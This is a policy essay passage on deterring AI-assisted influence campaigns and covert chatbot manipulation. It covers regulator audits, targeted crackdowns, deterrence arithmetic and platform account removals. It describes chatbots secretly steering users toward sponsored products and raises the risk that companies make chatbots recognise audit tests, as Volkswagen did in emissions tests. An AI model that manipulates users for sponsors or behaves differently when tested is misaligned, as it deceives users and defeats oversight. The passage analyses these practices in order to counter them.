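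AI may also leave fewer insiders to recruit as informants. The Bangladeshi operation needed one person and some software to write its false stories and schedule videos. Anthropic estimates that, without AI, the Iranian institutions would have needed a fully staffed office for their planning. But some campaigns still employ many people. OpenAI's Chinese user described hundreds of staff or more.

Employees may not know enough to report the operation they work for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. The centre hired local people who did real research and, according to OpenAI, had no idea they were working for a Russian operation. They could still have reported oddities, such as an employer they never met, if they had known whom to tell.

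### Audits and crackdowns

A regulator can test a company's chatbot itself instead of waiting for complaints. In the shopping experiment, secretly pushing sponsored books, instead of only listing them first, raised the share of people who chose one from 26.8% to 40.7%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, about 180 test conversations with each version would have an 80% chance of revealing a gap that large. The testers would write their own conversations, so nobody's privacy would suffer.

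The regulator would need to know which products had sponsors, another reason to collect payment records. It would also have to stop the company from recognising the tests. Volkswagen, for example, programmed cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

Random testing could be enough to deter some companies. Suppose a regulator tests five of the 100 largest chatbots each year, detects steering in 80% of the tested chatbots that do it, wins or settles 80% of those cases and collects 95% of the fines. An offending company would face a 3% chance of a sanction each year. That is about the break-even rate in the earlier example of a biased chatbot that earns €1 million a year. Testing ten chatbots a year would double the chance.

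Fake-account operators are too numerous to pursue all at once, so enforcers might do better to concentrate on a few at a time. Suppose a regulator can bring ten cases a year against 1,000 known offenders. If it spreads those cases evenly, each offender faces a 1% chance of a penalty. If it instead warns 20 of them and promises to pursue any who continue, anyone in that group who continues faces at least a 50% chance. If 15 stop, the regulator can pursue the other five and have five cases left for the next group.

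Hahn (2025) makes a similar argument about street crime in *Swift and Certain Punishment*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He argues that predictable penalties persuade most people to stop, which leaves more resources to deal with those who don't. He contrasts this with what the criminal justice scholar Mark Kleiman called "random draconianism", harsh punishment for whoever happens to get caught. A billion-euro fine for one covert operator in a thousand would be an example.

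Hahn cites Operation Ceasefire in Boston, where the authorities told gang members that violence would bring immediate consequences, and youth homicides fell by 63%. In High Point, North Carolina, drug dealers had to choose between stopping and being prosecuted, and violent crime in the area fell by 57%. But Hahn advocates this approach, and simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Youth homicide was also falling in many American cities around the time of the Boston project.

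The larger difficulty is that the police in both cities knew whom to warn. A regulator can identify chatbot companies, advertising agencies and influencers too, but it doesn't know who anonymous account sellers are until someone has traced them. Publicity may also lose its effect, as it did in the drunk-driving crackdown. A regulator could limit this by moving between groups and returning without notice.

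Crackdowns before elections carry an extra danger because a government could investigate its opponents first. Choosing targets by lottery, or by published criteria such as audience size, would make that harder.

### Blocking campaigns without punishing anyone

Platforms and AI companies can reduce an operator's gain without identifying him. If a marketer's campaign would earn €20,000, removing enough accounts to cut that income by 1% costs him €200, which is more than the €75 he can expect to lose to a fine. If removals cut the income by three quarters and he must spend €5,000 on new accounts, he would make no profit and has no reason to start.

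This approach had modest success against the campaign targeting Takaichi. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found that none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views and that its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The campaign might have failed anyway, since new accounts have few followers.

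Rybar's tweets suggest that a tweet's reach depends more on the account than on the writing. ChatGPT produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Limiting the reach of a few established accounts may therefore achieve more than deleting hundreds of new ones or having ChatGPT refuse to write the text.

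Blocked operators often come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned after OpenAI exposed it in 2024. It also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Cooperation between companies makes returning harder. A warning from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign, and the operator lost access to both services.

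Blocking accounts also does less against campaigns that publish through real news sites. The Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026 invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, starting in July 2025. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. When NPR reported on the case, posts by one of the invented writers were still up on the American site Daily Kos. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, so removing the remaining articles was the only measure left.

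Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms stop sharing advertising revenue with fake networks and give fake likes less weight in deciding what to show people. Real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so platforms can mistake them for fake networks. These measures don't silence anyone, so such a mistake does less harm than a wrongful ban. A user banned by mistake gets no trial and may never learn the reason, so Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to let users contest errors.

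Blocking accounts can make their operators harder to punish. A platform that immediately deletes a suspicious account stops the harm, but it also warns the operator and may lose the login and payment records that could identify him. Waiting makes little sense when the operator is probably a foreign agency that no court can reach. If the operator is a domestic marketer with assets and a regulator is ready to take the case, the platform might do better to leave a few accounts running for a week or two and keep their records for longer.
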